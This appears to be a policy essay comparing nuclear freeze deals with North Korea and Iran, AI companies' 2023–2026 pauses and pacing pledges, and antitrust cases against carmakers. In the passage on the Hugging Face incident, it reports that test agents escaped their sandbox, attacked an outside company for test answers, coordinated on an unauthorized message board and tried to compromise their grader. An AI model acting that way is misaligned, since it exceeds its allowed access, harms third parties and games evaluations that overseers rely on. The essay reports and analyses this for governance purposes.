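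The freeze lasted just over eight years. At 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, the small reactor would have produced about 48 kilograms in that time, enough for six bombs. The stored rods contained perhaps another 25 to 30 kilograms, enough for about three. The freeze only delayed the extraction of the plutonium in the rods, because North Korea reprocessed them soon after the inspectors left.

The two larger reactors account for most of the plutonium in any estimate that includes them. If North Korea had finished both by the end of 1999, three years of full operation would have yielded about 825 kilograms of plutonium, enough for roughly 100 bombs. This is an upper limit, because the country suffered a famine in the 1990s and might never have completed the reactors, run them at full power or reprocessed so much fuel. But it was building them in 1994, and it never finished either one, even after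 the deal collapsed. The lasting benefit of the freeze therefore probably came from halting their construction, though this attracted less attention than the fuel rods.

Against this, American aid to North Korea from 1995 to 1999 exceeded $645 million, including food, according to the House hearing. The oil secured another year of inactivity, but North Korea kept the plants and could therefore demand payment again. Under a later deal, the United States and other countries sent more oil in return for freezing and disabling the plutonium plants at Yongbyon. By December 2008 the United States had delivered all 200,000 tons it had promised, but the talks then stalled over verification, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). Critics objected to paying twice for the same thing, but whether that was foolish depends on the alternative, which in 2003 had been more plutonium.

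### Iran's limits and what it received

Iran reached its deal in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The text is attached to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015). Unlike North Korea, Iran could keep producing nuclear material, within limits that expired on different dates. Most of these limits were timed from January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps the deal required.

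| | Duration | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|
| **No more than 5,060 older centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz** | 10 years | 2026 |
| **Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent** | 15 years | 2031 |
| **No more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in stock** | 15 years | 2031 |
| **No enrichment at the underground Fordow plant** | 15 years | 2031 |
| **Surveillance of key centrifuge parts** | 20 years | 2036 |
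| **Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate** | 25 years | 2041 |

Iran could sell surplus enriched uranium at international prices and take natural uranium in return. The other powers would help it rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it would not produce weapons-grade plutonium, and would let it buy fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Iran's main benefit was relief from sanctions, which let it sell its oil freely again, insure its tankers and use much of the international banking system. This avoided KEDO's construction problem, because governments can lift sanctions in a day, and they did so the day the IAEA reported Iran's compliance.

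The United States could reverse the sanctions relief as easily as grant it. It promised to "cease the application" of its sanctions but left many of the underlying laws in force, and would ask Congress to end certain sanctions only after eight years. Iran, by contrast, had to remove the core vessel of its unfinished Arak reactor and fill the openings with concrete.

### The purchasing channel

Iran also needed a lawful way to import sensitive goods, such as pumps and valves that work in either a factory or a centrifuge plant. *Annex IV* of the deal, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, sets out an approved purchasing channel. If a company wanted to sell such an item, its government had to describe the item, name the buyer and supply a certificate signed by an Iranian authority stating where and how the buyer would use it. A working group of Iran and the six powers then had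 up to 30 working days to decide.

One member's objection could block the sale. Any two members could then refer it to the commission that oversaw the deal, but the commission could approve it only by consensus. Approved sales went to the Security Council, which had five working days to reject them. After delivery, the IAEA could visit the places where Iran used goods made specifically for nuclear use, and the exporting country could check how Iran used the other goods.

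The channel made cheating easier to recognize. Buying listed goods for a nuclear purpose outside it was already a violation, so a government that discovered Iran buying special valves that way did not have to show that they were for a secret plant. A similar channel could cover chips in an AI agreement. The drawback is that every supplier on the panel gets a veto over the other side's civilian industry, which it can use to cause delays as well as to guard against cheating.

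### Snapback

The drafters expected that Russia or China might veto any attempt to punish Iran, so they allowed UN sanctions to return without a vote to reimpose them. A participant that believed Iran was seriously violating the deal would first submit a complaint for a series of reviews, which could last up to 35 days unless the parties agreed to extend them. It could then notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically. Any permanent member could therefore restore them by vetoing the resolution, even if every other member objected.

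The process for restoring sanctions took about 65 days. American officials estimated that under the deal's limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, so sanctions could be restored within that time, although they would take longer to have an effect. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed, which reassured companies considering business in Iran.

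This mechanism, known as snapback, protected only one side. Iran could take a complaint that the United States had broken its promises all the way to the Security Council, but the only sanctions that could return were those against Iran. Iran's real remedy was a sentence in the deal under which it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". If the supplier defaulted, the deal therefore gave the party that had stopped little more than permission to start again.

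### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions that year, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Trump objected that the limits expired and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. The other powers stayed in, but they could not replace what Iran had lost, because foreign banks and companies feared exclusion from the American market. Britain, France and Germany set up a trading company to avoid American sanctions. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods, before they closed it.

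Iran kept to the limits for a year. From May 2019 it began to abandon them in steps, usually about 60 days apart, and offered to reverse those steps if it got the economic benefits back. It exceeded the 300-kilogram and 3.67 percent limits that July and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. In 2021 it enriched uranium to 20 percent and then to 60 percent, and stopped applying the IAEA's stronger inspection rules.

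Each step gave the other powers a chance to respond before the next, as North Korea's maintenance work had in 1998. Iran could not fully reverse the steps, because even if it diluted or exported its enriched uranium, its engineers would keep what they had learned from running better centrifuges. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Times of Israel's *After Israeli, US strikes, Europeans hope snapback threats push Iran to tougher* reports that further enrichment could turn that into material for as many as ten weapons.

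Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, less than two months before their right to do so expired. The Security Council failed to pass a resolution that would have kept the sanctions relief in place, and Iran responded that it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA, according to TRT World's *Iran says it will halt cooperation with IAEA*. Snapback in theory restored an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enrichment.

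The major powers disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. Russia and China say that the Europeans triggered snapback improperly and that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *مجلس الأمن يقر بحث تنفيذ عقوبات إيران* reports that the United States and Britain consider the old sanctions restored. In September 2026 the American ambassador said the UN committee overseeing them was at work again, but Kossaify (2026) ran under the headline *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Reversing the vote got around the veto, but it could not make Russia or China enforce the sanctions.

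### How things stood in late 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war. Under its terms, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The supplier's concession was again the easier one to reverse. The two governments did not reach a final agreement within the 60 days they had set.

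After the bombing and the restored sanctions, it was still unclear what had happened to the uranium. In November the IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has offered to resume inspections only as part of a wider deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported that on 5 December the Strait of Hormuz remained closed and an American naval blockade was in place, but that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, still described the June memorandum as a basis for talks.

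Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment. Iran will discuss the stockpile but refuses to send it abroad. Araghchi asked what the point of an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes", according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Trump wants a deal with no end date, in case a future American president is incompetent, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп має намір укласти з Іраном безстрокову угоду*. Removing the end date would not address Araghchi's concern, since the main limits in the 2015 deal still had between eight and thirteen years to run when Trump left it.

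### When the supplier defaults

A supplier's default is usually easy to see, because the oil has not arrived or the sanctions are back. It is harder to tell whether the supplier intended it. KEDO's delays came from contractors, debts and a reluctant Congress, and a bank may refuse Iranian business even when its own government permits it. Whatever the cause, the country that has stopped goes without what it was promised and must decide whether to wait or to treat the delay as a breach.

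A country that stops in exchange for supply can best protect itself against default by keeping the ability to restart. North Korea kept its fuel rods, and Iran kept its surplus centrifuges in monitored storage. But this ability also makes a breakout possible, so the supplier will press the country to give it up. A country that has seen suppliers default will demand more than a promise in return.

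One remedy is to deliver a reserve in advance. If a country needs twelve months to restart its own production, a twelve-month stock of fuel would let it restart after a cutoff without running short, so it could safely dismantle more of its plants. But if the country cheated, cutting off deliveries would not hurt it for a year. A neutral third party could hold the reserve and release it only if the supplier defaulted, although both sides would have to trust that party to decide who had defaulted.

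Several independent suppliers would also help, provided that no one of them could stop the rest. Iran had five other partners after 2018 but still lost most of the benefit, because their companies depended on the American financial system. Smaller exchanges would reduce the risk further. If the two sides exchange a month's supply for a month's restraint, neither loses much when the other stops. This works for oil, but not for a reactor that takes ten years to build. It also works poorly when the restraint involves dismantling a plant, because the country remains exposed long after it has used that month's supply.

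## AI companies' pauses and pacing pledges, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have never agreed with one another to stop or slow their work. Since 2023, they have stopped work individually, set conditions for stopping, and endorsed one another's statements. They have also signed one joint document, but it does not limit the pace of development. Nobody offered them an incentive to stop or slow down comparable to North Korea's fuel oil or Iran's sanctions relief.

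| | Step | Kind | What it committed anyone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March 2023** | Open letter for a six-month pause | Public appeal | Nothing |
| **From September 2023** | Conditions in companies' safety policies | Unilateral | Safeguards before releasing dangerous models |
| **June 2026** | Anthropic's statement on slowing down | Unilateral, conditional | Nothing unless rivals verifiably slowed |
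| **July 2026** | *Pacing the Frontier* | Joint appeal by staff | Nothing |
| **August and September 2026** | OpenAI's training pauses | Unilateral | Two short stops |
| **12 September 2026** | Amodei's first essay | Unilateral | Outside evaluators at Anthropic |
| **Mid-September 2026** | Support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Parallel statements | No shared limit |
| **29 September 2026** | White House accord | Joint pledge | Internal controls and outside audits |
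| **30 November 2026** | Amodei's second essay | Unilateral | A six-week delay and a 14-day wait |

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

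Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models at that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. He compared studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

This is a fair point about safety research, but the signers also wanted to give governments time to prepare, which didn't require better models to study. Waiting also made a pause more expensive. Unlike the biologists who renounced mirror bacteria early, AI companies began to seriously discuss slowing down only when they had huge revenues to lose.

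### Conditions that the companies could rewrite

The companies instead made promises about their own models. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. If tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company would not release it until suitable protections were in place. Other leading companies adopted similar policies.

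Anthropic had also promised to define its fourth level of precautions by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. By then it had published capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision.

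Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended vague early commitments as first versions that companies could test and improve, because mature standards might take decades to develop. This is a sensible way to develop a safety policy, but it is less suited to a pause between competitors, because a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know that the commitment will still hold next year.

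Later revisions made the companies' restraint depend on what their competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short, on the grounds that stopping would achieve little if competitors continued. Both changes follow from the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. They allowed a company to loosen its commitments when a rival was careless, but did not require it to show more restraint in return for a rival's restraint.

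### Slowing down if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own more capable successors. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the essay ended with a call for a slowdown. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same.

Taken at face value, the statement means Anthropic sees the race as a stag hunt, in which it would rather slow down than exploit a rival that had slowed. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would gain from saying the same thing, since it could do so without giving anything up and might persuade others to stop. The blog Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The statement was more useful for making Anthropic's restraint conditional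 on verified restraint elsewhere, because somebody would then have to develop the means of verification.

At the end of July, about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for American support for an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

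The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain why so many senior people signed the letter. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped laboratories would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

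### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

By then the signers had an example of what could go wrong. Earlier in July, OpenAI had tested an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents try to exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents, most of them running the research model, escaped from their isolated test environment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw and reached a machine with internet access.

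The agents concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and hundreds of them attacked its systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board and tried to compromise the program grading them. OpenAI said this happened because the models had become extremely focused on solving the test.

The damage was small, but Amodei worried that a more capable group of agents that behaved similarly could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic and Meta had reported less serious incidents. The model by Roussel and colleagues implies that a joint slowdown becomes easier to agree on if an incident makes several companies take a loss of control more seriously at the same time.

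According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI responded by pausing both work on its next Astra model and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios reported on 18 August that the reinforcement learning pause was two weeks long. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

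Both stops were closer to shutdowns for repairs than to a standstill between competitors. OpenAI chose what to stop and decided when the repairs were good enough, and no competitor had agreed to wait. The stops do show that a frontier developer can interrupt its most important training for days or weeks without collapsing, which companies had little reason to demonstrate before 2026.

### Amodei's plan and Trump's response

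Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make models safe and outsiders time to confirm that they were. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

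His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with an antitrust waiver to make the agreement legal. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

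Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk joined the call the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Four of the most important people in the industry now publicly supported slowing down, but each had only endorsed a proposal, and no common speed limit or starting date followed. The nuclear moratorium of 1958 also rested on separate announcements, but each government said it would stop testing, and the others could detect explosions.

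Within another day, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. His opposition was a serious obstacle because Amodei's second step needed legal help from the government. It also gave companies an easy excuse not to go beyond their statements.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump invited technology executives to the White House and presented a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signing for his company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that it describes:

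- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which made the accord the first joint pledge in the sequence. The meetings could produce something more specific. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

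The agreement has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. The companies did not promise to slow down, to stop training if an audit went badly, or to show their audits to one another. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

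The politicians and executives disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei called it "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, celebrated it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord is compatible with both views, since according to its text it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called Trump unserious about the risks. The flu researchers of 2012 had hoped to keep the government out, but in this case the government wanted the industry to regulate itself, while some of the industry's leaders were asking for laws.

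### Six weeks, 14 days and 60 to 90 days

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company was using the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

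Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would give up half its lead. That calculation holds only if delaying pretraining delays everything else by as much, which is doubtful. Researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models while they wait, and start the later run with better ideas.

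Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect. Even several times that estimate would be far less than six weeks.

Under the second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency extend the wait considerably.

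A waiting period slows research by making researchers use the old model for longer. Suppose a new model would let them work one and a half times as fast as its predecessor. During a 60-day wait, they complete work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so the wait delays them by 20 days. The delay grows if each new model brings a bigger improvement and if the rule applies to every generation, so the measure has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest.

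Lifland's estimates show the same pattern. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the 14-day wait matters more than the six-week delay, even though it is shorter.

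Under Amodei's proposed law, companies would also assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block its training or use. He would rather block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap the computing power used for research. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for these thresholds and that he presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

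### Evaluators inside the companies

In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what a company knows and what its evaluators know. Its earlier *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators observing models during training, speaking to employees and verifying that the company keeps its promises.

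METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or, generally, the design of the models. It can publish findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. METR may criticize these redactions without revealing what was removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Anthropic gave SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, this level of access to review the chemical and biological part of a risk report.

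OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It admitted four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

METR works inside both companies but cannot freely share what it learns at one with the other. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This separation protects trade secrets, and neither company would probably have let METR in without it. A competitor must therefore rely on what METR publishes, and Anthropic says it may need to keep private the information about compute and training that a rival would want when checking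 a slowdown.

Published findings can still reveal a lot. In November, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, METR reported that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Evaluators could also confirm that a company had not started pretraining before January, or had kept a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days, without disclosing how it builds models. This would come close to the inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe as ideal, which reveals compliance and little else. But the companies would have to let evaluators make such statements promptly, because a report that arrives three months later is of little use to a competitor that is only a few months ahead.

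Staffing is a problem too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents, though he preferred having them to having no one. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard. Six people may be plenty to check one simple promise, such as a training date, but certifying that a company is safe is a much larger task.

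### How the record compares with a standstill

Only a few of these steps, including Anthropic's pretraining delay and waiting period and OpenAI's pauses, specify an activity that stops. There is no agreed measure of "pacing" that several companies could promise to meet. The waiting period also depends on distinguishing capabilities research from safety research. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning may advance both, and for now Anthropic decides how to classify such work.

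Verification is also incomplete. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date and nobody outside will see the new one. The embedded evaluators are probably an exception, but competitors have no right to the information. The post also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October. It accepts that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

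AI companies have almost never reciprocated one another's pauses or pledges. Anthropic's June statement was conditional on other developers, but none met the condition, and in November the company delayed its own training without waiting for them. A unilateral delay avoids the problem of who goes first, but competitors lose nothing by carrying on. Chinese developers have made no such commitments. Amodei says the American lead over them is rarely more than six to 12 months, and he proposes to protect it with chip export controls. The New Indian Express argues that his plan therefore resembles the case in which a leader slows down and a laggard speeds up to take advantage, and that making the laggard more afraid of catastrophe would help more than restricting its chips.

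The companies' pauses and pledges still allow them to sell existing models and release new ones. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November while its next pretraining run was on hold. This freedom makes a delay easier to accept, as existing fleets did for the naval holiday. But no company receives anything from the others for waiting, and customers who want the most capable model can switch to a developer that does not wait.

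Each company also decides for itself when to end its pause. OpenAI restarted when it was satisfied with its repairs, and Anthropic will start pretraining when it is satisfied with its safety work. A competitor that wanted to match the delay would not know how long it would last. Competitors also have little time to respond if a rival breaks a pause. With leads of a few months, a company that finds out only when the rival releases a new model may already be behind. By contrast, the naval powers' treaty required a party to give two years' notice before leaving.

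### Critics who want a real pause

Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposed law but thinks it would gain far too little time. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

The disagreement depends largely on how long alignment will take. If a year or two of extra work is enough, as Amodei believes it could be, American companies might be able to finish it before China catches up. Lifland expects alignment to take many years, longer than any American lead could last, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

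Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if every country joined. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. A yes would mean that he mainly fears being exploited, which verification could address. If he would still refuse, verification would not persuade Anthropic to stop completely, though the company might still agree to slow down.

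Mowshowitz also doubts that mandatory tests and risk reports would have much force. A company that wanted to satisfy only the letter of the rules could write a report for the regulator and do something else in practice, and he says that the companies have not fully delivered employee-like access. The political communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is even more skeptical about leaving such decisions to the industry. In a shorter version, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, have influence because they are backed by serious government penalties, whereas METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine it.

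Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution, and his November proposals would let the government block a model. Such a law would answer much of Karpf's argument about penalties, but until Congress passes one, the evaluators depend on the companies' permission.

### The charge of self-interest

Other critics think slowing down serves the companies' business interests. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that expensive rules would keep out new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking "regulatory capture" through fear, and he used the phrase again about the November proposals.

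The American Conservative also questions METR's independence. It reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties are a reason to have several evaluators and to let someone other than the company choose them, but they do not show that METR softened a finding. METR also reported that Anthropic's development had doubled in speed, which was inconvenient for a company promising to slow down. The magazine claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion, whereas Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least that much in evaluation over five years.

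The timing raised suspicion. Karpf observed in September that Amodei's worries had led him to call for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's share sale. Altman, by contrast, said later that month that OpenAI would postpone its own sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of Amodei's November essay. Tech Trenches, which sees the announcement as marketing, concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Even so, investors did not treat the loss of six weeks as serious.

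In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded from years of covering technology companies that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe AI is dangerous. They may well believe this and profit from it too. A standstill does not depend on pure motives, so the proposals are better evidence than anyone's sincerity.

By that test, the charge of self-interest is strongest against mandatory audits, since a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford them more easily than a challenger can. Amodei replies that the law would exempt smaller companies and apply only at the frontier, but a challenger would then face the full cost just as it caught up. The waiting period is harder to explain as a way to protect incumbents. It applies to a model with significantly greater capabilities, so the leading developer would have to set aside its main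 research advantage for two or three months while its competitors worked to catch up.

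## Carmakers' pacts on clean technology and the competition law facing AI companies

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver because American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, and a court might treat a joint AI pause as such an agreement. Governments have already pursued companies for agreeing to hold a technology back. Two of these cases involved carmakers and equipment that would have made car exhaust cleaner.

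### Smog controls in California

In the early 1950s scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. The American carmakers responded with a joint research program run by their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to share pollution-control patents without charge. The agreement let every carmaker use good inventions, but a company had little reason to hurry to invent a better device if it had to share it with its rivals.

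On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, partly by agreeing to install new devices only on a common date. They allegedly waited until the 1963 models to install nationwide a simple device that sends leaking engine gases back to be burned, although they could have done so a year earlier.

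The carmakers had also told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved four devices made by other companies, and under state law that approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. Within months the carmakers announced that they could have their own devices ready for 1966. This reversal is the best evidence for the accusation, and it also shows how an outsider with a working product can end a pact to delay.

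In October 1969, before the case went to trial, a court approved a consent decree, a settlement in which the companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. They promised not to restrain the development or installation of pollution controls and to let anyone use the shared patents without royalties. They also accepted limits on exchanging confidential technical information and on making joint statements to regulators about emission standards. Several cities and states objected because, without a trial, they would have to prove the conspiracy themselves in their own lawsuits.

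### Diesel exhaust in Europe

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these gases by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. More AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed this trade-off at regular technical meetings. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use.

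On 8 July 2021 the European Commission ruled that the carmakers had broken EU competition law by assuring one another that none would compete by cleaning its exhaust more than the law required. Each could lawfully have decided on its own to do only what the law required. The decision was separate from the scandal over Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, and the Commission did not find that the companies had agreed to break emissions law. The Commission reduced the fines because this was its first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets.

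The fines came to €875 million, of which Volkswagen owed about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission objected to the companies agreeing on how little of the technology to use, but it told them it had no objection to cooperation that made the technology usable, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and joint development of dosing software.

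In both cases the carmakers were accused of holding back technology that protected the public, so the precedents apply more directly to agreements about AI safeguards than to an AI pause, which would hold back the hazard. If frontier developers agreed not to test their models more thoroughly than the White House accord required, they would repeat the AdBlue arrangement almost exactly.

### What counts as an agreement

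Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A violation requires at least two parties, so a company that pauses development on its own does not commit one. The Supreme Court also held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors is not enough to prove an agreement. Anthropic's decision to delay its own pretraining is therefore fairly safe under Section 1.

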